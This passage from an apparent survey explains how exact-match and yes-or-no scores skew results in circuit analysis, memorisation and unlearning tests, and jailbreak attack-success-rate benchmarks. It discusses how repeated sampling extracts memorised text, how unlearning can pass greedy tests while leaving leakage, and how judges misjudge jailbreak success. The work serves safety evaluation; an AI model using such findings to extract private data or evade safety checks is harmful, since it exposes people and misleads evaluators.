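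Kousar and Zia used a stricter control for image classifiers. They replaced the output of a block (a larger component than a head) with its average, then compared the loss of accuracy with that from a disturbance of the same size at the same place. The disturbance was the same change shuffled across the block's channels, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. On 50,000 images, the two losses were almost the same in MambaVision-T, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points for the average difference across its blocks. In two other models, replacing a block's output reduced accuracy more than the shuffled disturbance did, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other, so the test can detect a difference.

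The result for MambaVision-T partly reflects how little the model depends on any one block, since removing one caused an average drop of only 0.34 points. The choice of score also mattered. Log-probability showed small effects, up to about 0.1, that were specific to some blocks, but the rank of the correct label among the 1,000 possible labels showed almost none. Kousar and Zia conclude that the ablations changed the model's confidence but not its evidence for the label. A graded score may therefore detect changes that have little to do with how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones.

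They also found that damage can compound even when the answer is short. Removing all blocks of one type from a MambaVision model lowered accuracy 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as removing each block separately did in total. Each image has only one label, so the compounding can't come from multiplying token accuracies. Shuffled disturbances to the same groups of blocks compounded much less, which suggests that the blocks can partly compensate for one another's absence.

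In another experiment, accuracy showed an effect that a graded score did not. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared four heads in the first layer of a language model with four others from the same layer. It reports both accuracy on a task built to test the heads and the ordinary language-modelling loss.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on the test task | Language-modelling loss |
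|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four candidate heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four comparison heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The loss rose by 0.117 without the candidate heads and by 0.096 without the comparison heads, so by this score the two sets look almost equally important. Accuracy on the test task fell by 69 points without the candidate heads but did not fall without the comparison heads. This shows that removing four heads does not always ruin the task. It doesn't show how much thresholds enlarged the 69-point drop, because the loss measures a different ability and is not a graded score for the same answers.

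Removing the candidate heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points. These drops add up to 37 points, only about half of the drop from removing the heads together. A researcher who had tested each head alone might have dismissed the three with the smallest drops.

### Probability and the logit difference

Even two continuous scores can make different components look important. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the correct name's logit starts 5 below the wrong name's. Three components each raise the correct name's logit by 2 relative to the wrong name's. The table shows how much credit each component gets if a researcher adds them one at a time, in the order shown.

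| Component added | Logit difference after adding it | Gain in logit difference | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 points | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | 1.7 | 22 points | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 46 points | 1 |

Accuracy gives all the credit to the third component, although each contributed equally to the logits. Probability exaggerates the third component less, but still gives it more than ten times as much credit as the first. Log-probability gives the most credit to the first, because it levels off as the correct name becomes likely. If the researcher had added the components in another order, these scores would have given the most credit to different ones.

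Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference the most natural of these scores because a transformer adds its components' outputs together. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the same addition may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other components.

The choice of score changes results on real models too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The researchers changed the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the original answer. Then they restored the original activity at one token position at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the answer recovered. Earlier work had suggested that the last token of the subject's name was especially important.

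To compare positions, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token looks more important.

| How the prompt was changed | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject's tokens | 1.74 | 0.77 |

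When the prompt contains another subject, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but they look nearly equal by logit difference. With random noise, the two scores rank the tokens in opposite orders. Both scores are continuous, so replacing an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one doesn't settle where the model retrieves the fact.

Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda showed this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, and then restored the heads' original activity one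 at a time.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant an effect of about −0.027 or lower. But no head could score below −0.03, because a probability can't be negative. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring effects by probability detected neither head. The logit difference detected both heads in both tests.

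The logit difference can be misleading too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch may raise it just by damaging the model. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one, where the model scores the wrong name much higher. A patch that makes the two names' scores equal brings the difference to 0. This would count as recovering half of the original behaviour, even though the patch only removed the model's information about the names. They advise checking each name's score separately.

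Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous scores mainly for exploratory work, where a researcher patches components one at a time and most contribute only part of an answer. Continuous scores are especially important when other components compensate for the one removed. In one case they describe, backup heads restored about 70% of what a missing head had contributed. The unrestored 30% is usually visible in the logit difference, but it may not change the model's top answer.

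To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher patches everything outside it and checks whether the model can still do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda expect a nearly yes-or-no result here, so accuracy is suitable and all reasonable scores should agree. That expectation is safest for short answers. If a circuit has a per-token accuracy of 98% and the whole model has 99.9%, those are also their exact-match scores on one-token answers. On 20-token answers, with independent errors, exact match falls to 67% for the circuit and 98% for the model. The researcher would then have to decide whether to count the circuit as confirmed when it nearly always gets the token right but fails on a third of the answers.

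### Answers of several tokens

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, observes that almost all research on model internals uses tasks with one-token answers. Thresholds affect those results, but compounding doesn't. For longer answers, Sun defines two patching scores based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. For an answer of L tokens,

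next-token score = sum over positions t of KL(intact model's prediction, patched model's prediction), given the correct earlier tokens

joint-token score = sum over positions t of the average KL(intact model's prediction, patched model's prediction), given earlier tokens that the intact model generated

Neither the next-token score nor the joint-token score is all-or-nothing, because each position adds its own contribution. The next-token score uses teacher forcing and takes little compute to calculate exactly. The joint-token score accounts for the different answers the intact model might write, but the number of possible answers grows so quickly with length that researchers have to approximate the score.

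The intact model supplies the earlier tokens, so even the joint-token score doesn't show how the patched model would continue from its own mistakes. Both scores also measure change, not correctness, so a patch that corrects a wrong answer may score as high as one that ruins a right answer. Both are sums, so they tend to grow with answer length, which can make a component look specific to a task with long answers.

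Sun used next-token patching to compare the circuits that Google's small Gemma 2 2B model uses to add numbers of one to eight digits. Exact-match accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points depending on whether the longer number came first. Swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, so answer length can't explain this difference, although exact match may have magnified it. The circuits also differed between the two orders, which fits Sun's suggestion that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter.

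Sun also fitted a compounding formula to the exact-match scores of problems with similar circuits. It assumes that a long sum consists of many one-digit sums, each with 95% accuracy:

exact match = b − c × 0.95^(a × number of digits)

The fit had an R² above 0.99, but this is weak evidence for compounding. The formula has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and each curve covers only eight digit lengths. Because a is adjustable, replacing 0.95 with any other number between 0 and 1 would give exactly the same fit. The result shows that accuracy falls along a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that the model makes independent mistakes at the assumed rate.

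#### Circuits found on the first token

Another common approach to long answers is to score only their first token. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) searched for circuits this way and later tested some of them on whole answers. In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. The answer is "2 * 5", but they scored only the "2" when searching for the circuit.

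They measured each circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's normal behaviour it preserves when they patch everything outside it. For this task, they calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on an altered prompt) / (score on the normal prompt − score on the altered prompt)

On the first token, the arithmetic task's own circuit in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.57. Circuits from three purely linguistic tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", reached 0.31 to 0.35 on the same arithmetic task. This could suggest that grammar and arithmetic use many of the same components.

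Kisako and colleagues then rescored the same circuits with the average log-probability per token over the whole answer. The three linguistic circuits now did worse on the arithmetic question compared with that question's own circuit, so the first-token score had exaggerated the overlap. Results for the other three tasks changed less. The pattern stayed almost the same when the answer was a sum written in words, and most of the pattern remained when the model had to convert expressions between digits and words.

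The average log-probability is a continuous score that adjusts for length, so exact match can't have caused the drop. Kisako and colleagues suggest that producing the whole expression may simply be harder than producing its first number. They ran this check on only one model. They also didn't search for new circuits using whole answers, and such a search might have selected different connections.

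#### Soft and hard faithfulness

Faithfulness itself can be graded or all-or-nothing. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, define a soft and a hard version:

soft faithfulness = circuit's score / full model's score

hard faithfulness = 1 if the circuit and the full model choose the same final token, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 between the right and wrong completions. A circuit with a difference of 1 has a soft faithfulness of 25%, but a hard faithfulness of 1 as long as no third token has a higher logit than the right one. If the circuit's difference falls to −0.1, soft faithfulness drops only to −2.5%, while hard faithfulness drops to 0.

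Soft faithfulness is more common, but Haklay and colleagues prefer the hard version because it is closer to the model's behaviour, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model outputs. Hard faithfulness doesn't require the output to be correct. In a test of gender bias, they chose questions that the model got wrong because of bias, so a faithful circuit had to reproduce the mistake. Their tests compare only one token per question. Requiring a circuit to match every token of a long answer would bring back compounding.

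Adding up graded effects can also hide important components. A connection may help at one position in the text and hurt at another, so its total effect is close to zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small twice, once letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions and once adding their absolute values. The lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Repeating the same method on different subsets of the data changed the list by only 3.9%.

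A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. For example, some studies removed whole components while others removed single connections, and they differed in what they used as replacements. When Miller and colleagues tested known circuits with different methods, they found that seemingly minor choices could change faithfulness a great deal. Faithfulness percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies all use the logit difference.

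### Ablations scored both ways

The most direct way to test whether exact match inflates a component's importance is to measure both sequence accuracy and token accuracy on the same ablated model. Such paired results are scarce, so the argument relies mostly on the arithmetic of how token errors compound and on experiments that compare other pairs of scores.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) ablated the parts of a small model that adds five-digit numbers. For each part, it reports the percentage of questions the model gets wrong without it and which digits of the answer are affected. A breakdown by digit can distinguish a part that handles one column from a part the whole sum depends on, even if removing either makes the same number of answers wrong.

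*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) plots the effects of removing attention heads on a difference in token loss and on accuracy in tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt. As a control, it also removes random heads from particular layers. The two scores measure different aspects of learning from context, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of requiring a whole answer to be right.

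*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports token and sequence accuracy together, but for intact models. The models are transformers that researchers can translate into readable programs. The last column below can be calculated from the other two if all sequences in a task have the same length.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Share of tokens wrong in a failed sequence |
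|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 20% |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% | 15% |
| Counting symbols that occur equally often | 98.41% | 97.45% | 62% |

On the ranking task, the model gets more than four in five tokens right but fewer than one in six sequences. Bracket matching has higher token accuracy than counting but lower sequence accuracy, because the mistakes in counting are concentrated in fewer sequences. If ablations also differ in how they spread mistakes across sequences, the component that looks most important by token accuracy may not look most important by sequence accuracy.

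## Safety tests: verbatim memorisation and attack success rates

Developers also use all-or-nothing scores to judge whether a model is safe to release. One common test checks for memorised training data, since a model that repeats its training text could expose private information or reproduce copyrighted work. The evaluator gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This is exact match on a long answer, except that a match counts against the model. Because all 50 tokens must match, a small fall in per-token probabilities can make the passage seem no longer memorised.

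Another common test sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Here compounding often raises the measured rate instead of lowering it, because many evaluators count the model as complying with a request if any one of many tries produces a harmful answer.

### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Most memorisation tests use greedy decoding, which gives a single fixed answer per passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a memorised passage. Pythia 12B was given the start of a passage from its training data. The correct token was the model's top choice at each of the next 36 positions, but only its second choice at the 37th. Greedy decoding picked the wrong token there and did not return to the original text, so the test recorded no leak. Given the correct 37th token,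 the model ranked each of the remaining 13 correct tokens first. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

This chance, p_z, is the product of the 50 correct tokens' probabilities, which evaluators can calculate in one teacher-forced pass. If somebody asks n times, the chance of never getting the passage is (1 − p_z)^n. To get it at least once with probability p, they need

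n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For p_z = 0.162, this gives 4 tries for an even chance of seeing the passage and about 17 for a 95% chance.

Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of them under the greedy test and 9.04% with unlimited sampling. The remaining passages each contain at least one token outside the model's top 40, so sampling from the top 40 could never produce them. The figures for Pythia 12B were 3.07% and 16.07%.

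The greedy test can also overstate the risk. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but sampling reproduces it only about once in 200 tries. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B and counted a passage as leaked if sampling had at least a 50% chance of producing an exact copy within a given number of tries. The sampling leak rate came close to the greedy rate only after more than 17 tries per passage. When they required a 99.9% chance, it took more than 169 tries.

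The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every number of tries.

### How a leak can seem to disappear

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model. Suppose it lowers the probability of each correct token in a memorised passage from 0.98 to 0.90.

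| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct token | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Chance of the exact passage in 1 try | 36% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one exact copy in 10 tries | 99% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one exact copy in 1,000 tries | nearly 100% | 99.4% |

A developer who samples once per passage could report that unlearning removed almost 99% of the leakage, which would be true for users who ask once. But the model still gives each correct token a probability of 90%, so somebody who asks 1,000 times will almost certainly get the passage.

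With greedy decoding, an even smaller change can remove the leak from the test results. Suppose 49 tokens of a passage each have probability 0.99 and one has 0.55. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage. If unlearning lowers the 0.55 to 0.45 and raises a wrong token to 0.50, greedy exact match falls from 1 to 0, although the chance of sampling the passage falls only from 34% to 27.5%.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning research on these grounds. Most evaluations of unlearning still use greedy decoding, and an earlier evaluation that drew several samples averaged the leakage across them, which doesn't show how the risk grows when a user keeps asking. In one of the paper's examples, the model assigns much higher probability to the rest of a sensitive answer once it has sampled the first sensitive token. An unlearning method that mainly suppresses the first token could therefore pass a greedy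 test while leaving most of the answer in place.

Greedy extraction may understate the benefit of deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text from the training data. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on phone numbers that appeared in its training data with varying frequency. Phone numbers that were repeated more often leaked more by both measures, and the gap between the sampling rate and the greedy rate widened. This suggests that deduplication would lower the sampling rate by more percentage points than the greedy rate. However, Hayes and colleagues compared different phone numbers within one model and did not retrain it on deduplicated data.

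### Copies that are almost exact

Exact match also misses copies with trivial differences. A filter that blocks only exact copies would reduce the measured leakage to zero but let through a passage with one changed space. The near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues, the source of the earlier example from *The Great Gatsby*, measures this kind of leakage by adding up the probabilities of all continuations within five token edits of the original 50 tokens.

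With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion continuations differ from the original in at most two places, too many to check individually. Estimating a small risk reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 answers per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, and add up the probabilities of the near copies it finds. The total is a lower bound on the risk, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

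The table gives the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that count as extracted from OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. With sampling, a passage counts if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it on each try.

| | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest for the same model and passages. Rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so lucky guesses alone do not explain the higher rates under the looser definitions.

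For some passages, exact match misses nearly all of the risk. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell below the cutoff when only exact copies counted but passed it when near copies also counted. Under the sampling rule, the model had no chance of producing an exact copy of 1,289 of these. The chance of a near copy averaged 8.6% across the 1,606 passages and reached 86% for one. For another, the model had a 78% chance of writing a version that differed only by a space after a dash.

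Near-verbatim extraction is still scored yes or no, with one cutoff for the number of edits and another for the probability, so a copy with six edits scores zero.

### Books, and what the cutoff does to a comparison

Copyright disputes are usually about particular works, so an average over random training passages can mislead. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculating the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce the next 50 exactly. They then measured how much of the book lay in continuations whose probability was above a chosen cutoff. Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's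 *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book.

The next table shows how much of that *Harry Potter* book two Llama models could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, at three probability cutoffs. The second column gives the 50th root of each cutoff, which is the typical probability per token.

| Cutoff for the 50-token piece | Typical probability per token | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference | Ratio |
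|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.2% | 25.5% | 90.9% | 65 points | 3.6 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 15.0% | 75.4% | 60 points | 5.0 |
| 50% | 98.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 39 points | 9.8 |

Llama 3.1 clearly memorised more at every cutoff. Raising the cutoff shrinks its lead in percentage points but nearly triples the ratio, so the same measurements could support a claim that the gap narrows or that it widens. The cutoffs cover only about seven percentage points of per-token probability, although they look far apart.

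The length of the opening also affects how much a model can reproduce. At a cutoff of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when given 800.

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter*. They prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and added only chapter headings where the model stopped. The copy's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 means identical. Under exact match on the whole book, it would have scored 0 because of differences in spacing, capitals and the occasional missing line.

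### Setting the cutoff with text the model has never seen

A cutoff for memorisation needs justification, since a good model can sometimes predict the next words of a text it wasn't trained on. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues checked their cutoff of 0.1% on novels published after Llama 3.1's training. In one novel, every 50-token continuation had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, so the cutoff was very cautious.

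Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this check into a procedure in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They score control passages that resemble the training passages but date from after the model was trained, and choose how often the test may wrongly flag one as memorised. With 5,000 controls and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is the fifth-highest control score. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores above that cutoff.

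The controls matter most for short passages. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The test's false-positive rate, calculated from the controls, was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage could be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only control that matched turned out to contain text from the training data. Compounding is useful here because a model can easily guess a few tokens of a passage it hasn't memorised, but almost never 50 in a row.

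For sampling, the controls led to a cutoff of 0.95 for 10-token passages and about 0.000009 for 50-token passages. These correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 99.5% and 79%. A single cutoff for both lengths would be far too lenient for the short passages or far too strict for the long ones.

For whole books, the researchers used a later book by the same author as the control. The resulting probability cutoffs for Llama 3.1 70B lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But if a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, somebody sampling a thousand answers per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7% if near copies count. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model has memorised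 from what somebody could realistically extract. A safety measure might greatly reduce the amount of extractable text while hardly changing how much the model has memorised.

### Turning a harmful answer into yes or no

Tests of harmful requests also involve a cutoff. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, and the usual measure of its effect is the attack success rate. A judge, which may be a person, a word list or another model, decides whether each response counts as a success. Some responses fall between refusal and full compliance, since a model may refuse and then give some of the information anyway, or sound cooperative while providing nothing useful.

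*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) grades each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One scale measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures whether it helps someone carry out the act. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response with a 1 on both scales counts the same as an outright refusal.

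The effect on comparisons is easiest to work out with the published StrongREJECT scoring rule, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A refusal scores 0. Any other response gets ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. Imagine three models whose responses all get the same ratings within each model.

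| Model | Specificity | Convincingness | Average score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.63 | 100% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 100% |

A and B differ by one step on one rating, but their success rates differ by 100 percentage points. B and C differ by three steps, but their success rates are the same. Real responses vary more, which makes the jump less abrupt, but the success rate still changes most when responses close to the cutoff change.

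Researchers don't agree on the cutoff for a successful attack. According to Maple and colleagues, some studies count any response without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful aim. They give this as one reason they sometimes couldn't reproduce published success rates.

A cutoff can also hide harm that remains after a safety measure. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents, models that can use tools, on a severity scale that starts at L0 for no consequential action. A filter on the agents' tools brought the yes-or-no attack success rate to zero, but the severity scale still showed some leakage. Without the filter, the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini was 48%, although 70% of its runs reached L3 or higher. Three other models stayed at L0 in every run, so their zero success rates do not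 hide harm just below the cutoff. These results cover only one set of tasks and one type of attack.

Graded scores can add noise as well as information, because people may agree that a response is unacceptable and still disagree about its grade. When nine people rated the same 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scales underlying it.

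### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. Nguyen and colleagues scored one category of jailbreak on three models, with 50 requests each. The success rate was 96.0% with a word list that counts every response without a known refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a model applying the StrongREJECT rule. The researchers looked at 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request in English, which the word list counts as a success.

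The word list is an extreme case, but no judge was consistently stricter than the others. In another category, the attack success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the StrongREJECT judge. The study has no human labels for these responses, so it can't show which rate was more accurate.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general chat models flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, and 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. If half the responses in a set were harmful and these figures held, the measured attack success rate would be 58% with the classifier and could be anywhere from about 3% to 40% with the chat models.

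A judge may also be wrong about individual responses and still give nearly the right success rate. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. In one set, people had marked 73 of the 330 responses (22%) as successful jailbreaks. Only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge reported were real, but it also missed about a quarter of the real successes, so the errors nearly cancelled. By calculation from Mu's figures, it would have reported a success rate of about 26%.

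Such errors don't cancel equally for every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (share of harmful responses flagged) × a + (share of safe responses flagged) × (1 − a)

where a is the true rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. For one system it flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of safe ones, and for the other 90% and 30%. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, a difference of 14 points between equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

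The MLCommons results show that these errors are hard to correct for afterwards. On 859 labelled responses, the benchmark's automatic judges missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. In the benchmark, they flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Both rates would have been at least 37.9% if the judges had wrongly flagged safe responses as often as they did in the labelled set. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark, so the error rates measured on them can't be used to correct the benchmark results.

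The rise from 11.08% to 18.65% also averages very different changes. For violent crimes, the measured rate rose more than tenfold, from 1.56% to 16.67%. But the lower figure corresponds to 3 of 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so two more or two fewer violations would change the ratio greatly.

The best method Mu tested, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of responses in one set and 95.2% in the other. It breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, which suggests that structured judging helps. The researchers who proposed JADES also built one of the two test sets, though JADES led on both. *The Great Pretender* (2026) is more pessimistic about the field, citing a study by Schwinn and others in which model judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to jailbreaks. Judges that do well on one set of responses may therefore do badly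 on another.

### Success in any of n tries

Many studies count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of several responses passes the judge. If each try independently succeeds with probability a, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − a)^n

The term (1 − a)^n is the chance that the model passes, meaning that it responds safely on all n tries. It has the same form as p^L, with tries in place of tokens, so this score is also all-or-nothing.

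Suppose a safety measure cuts the success rate per try from 1% to 0.1%.

| Tries per request | Before the measure | After the measure | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 54 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 37 |

In every row, the safety measure cuts the attack's success rate per try by a factor of ten. An evaluator who allows one try might call the improvement negligible, one who allows 100 might call it dramatic, and one who allows 1,000 might conclude that the model is still unsafe.

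For the same reason, success rates aren't comparable when they're based on different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses did, while the older method had only one response per request. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a success rate of 98%, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method is better.

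Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. On a published set of 160 requests, the reported rate for Llama 2 7B Chat was 31% with one response to each plain request. When they drew 50 responses per request at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random, the rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a method that gets 50 tries should at least beat 50 plain repetitions. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, so answering them is not much of a safety failure.

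The formula assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed, which is as doubtful as assuming equal accuracy for every token. If each request has a 20% chance per try, almost every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the share that succeed at least once stays at 20% however many tries are made. Chouldechova and colleagues found that as they raised the temperature, the average success rate per try stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

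*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this variation to forecast the risk at large n from a few tries. It fits a distribution of success probabilities across requests instead of a single average. The paper also reports that the ranking of methods can change as the number of tries grows, so a ranking based on one try may not hold for a persistent attacker.

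Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will flag at least one of 100 safe responses 63% of the time, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a method which generates many candidates may seem stronger just because it collects false positives. Nguyen and colleagues' results may contain some of these. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. With one response each, the success rate was 0% by both the word list and the StrongREJECT judge. With 100 responses each, it was 100% by the word list and 50% by the StrongREJECT judge, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. The 50% may well include real failures that a single try would have missed, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many there were.

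### When a single leak matters

Measuring gradual change can miss the purpose of a safety test. If a model reveals someone's credit card number, the leak is harmful even if the other 99 answers were harmless. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a card or phone number by other means, and so pick the right answer out of many wrong ones. For such an attacker, the chance of at least one exact copy in n tries is the right measure. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some safety tests only need to prove that a failure is possible, for which one example is enough.

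The reply is right about the outcome, but it doesn't settle how many tries to count. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues argue that the legal case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce copyrighted text than if a user needs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy. Limiting requests per user can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model. They also note that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and that a court might treat the model itself as a copy of a book it has memorised. In that case, the memorised text could matter even if nobody extracts it.

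A single leak also doesn't show how much a safety measure has changed a model. The measure in the last table cuts the success rate per try from 1% to 0.1%. If a million people each made one harmful request, it would reduce harmful answers from about 10,000 to 1,000. But someone who repeated one request 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

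## Long tasks where every step must succeed

The strongest case for all-or-nothing scores comes from agents that carry out many-step tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work by XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a task where the agent submits an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among several receipts, trace the order through the user's email and bank account, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. If it does all of this but enters the wrong amount, it has completed most of the steps and the claim is still wrong. The user may be worse off than with no claim, since somebody has to notice the mistake and withdraw it. A score of 90% would describe the agent's work fairly, but anyone deciding whether to delegate expense claims needs to know how often the finished claim is right.

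The argument is weaker when mistakes are easy to see and fix. A draft report with one section missing can still save the user most of a day. Partial credit measures something useful in such cases, provided the user checks the work.

### How far a model gets before its first mistake

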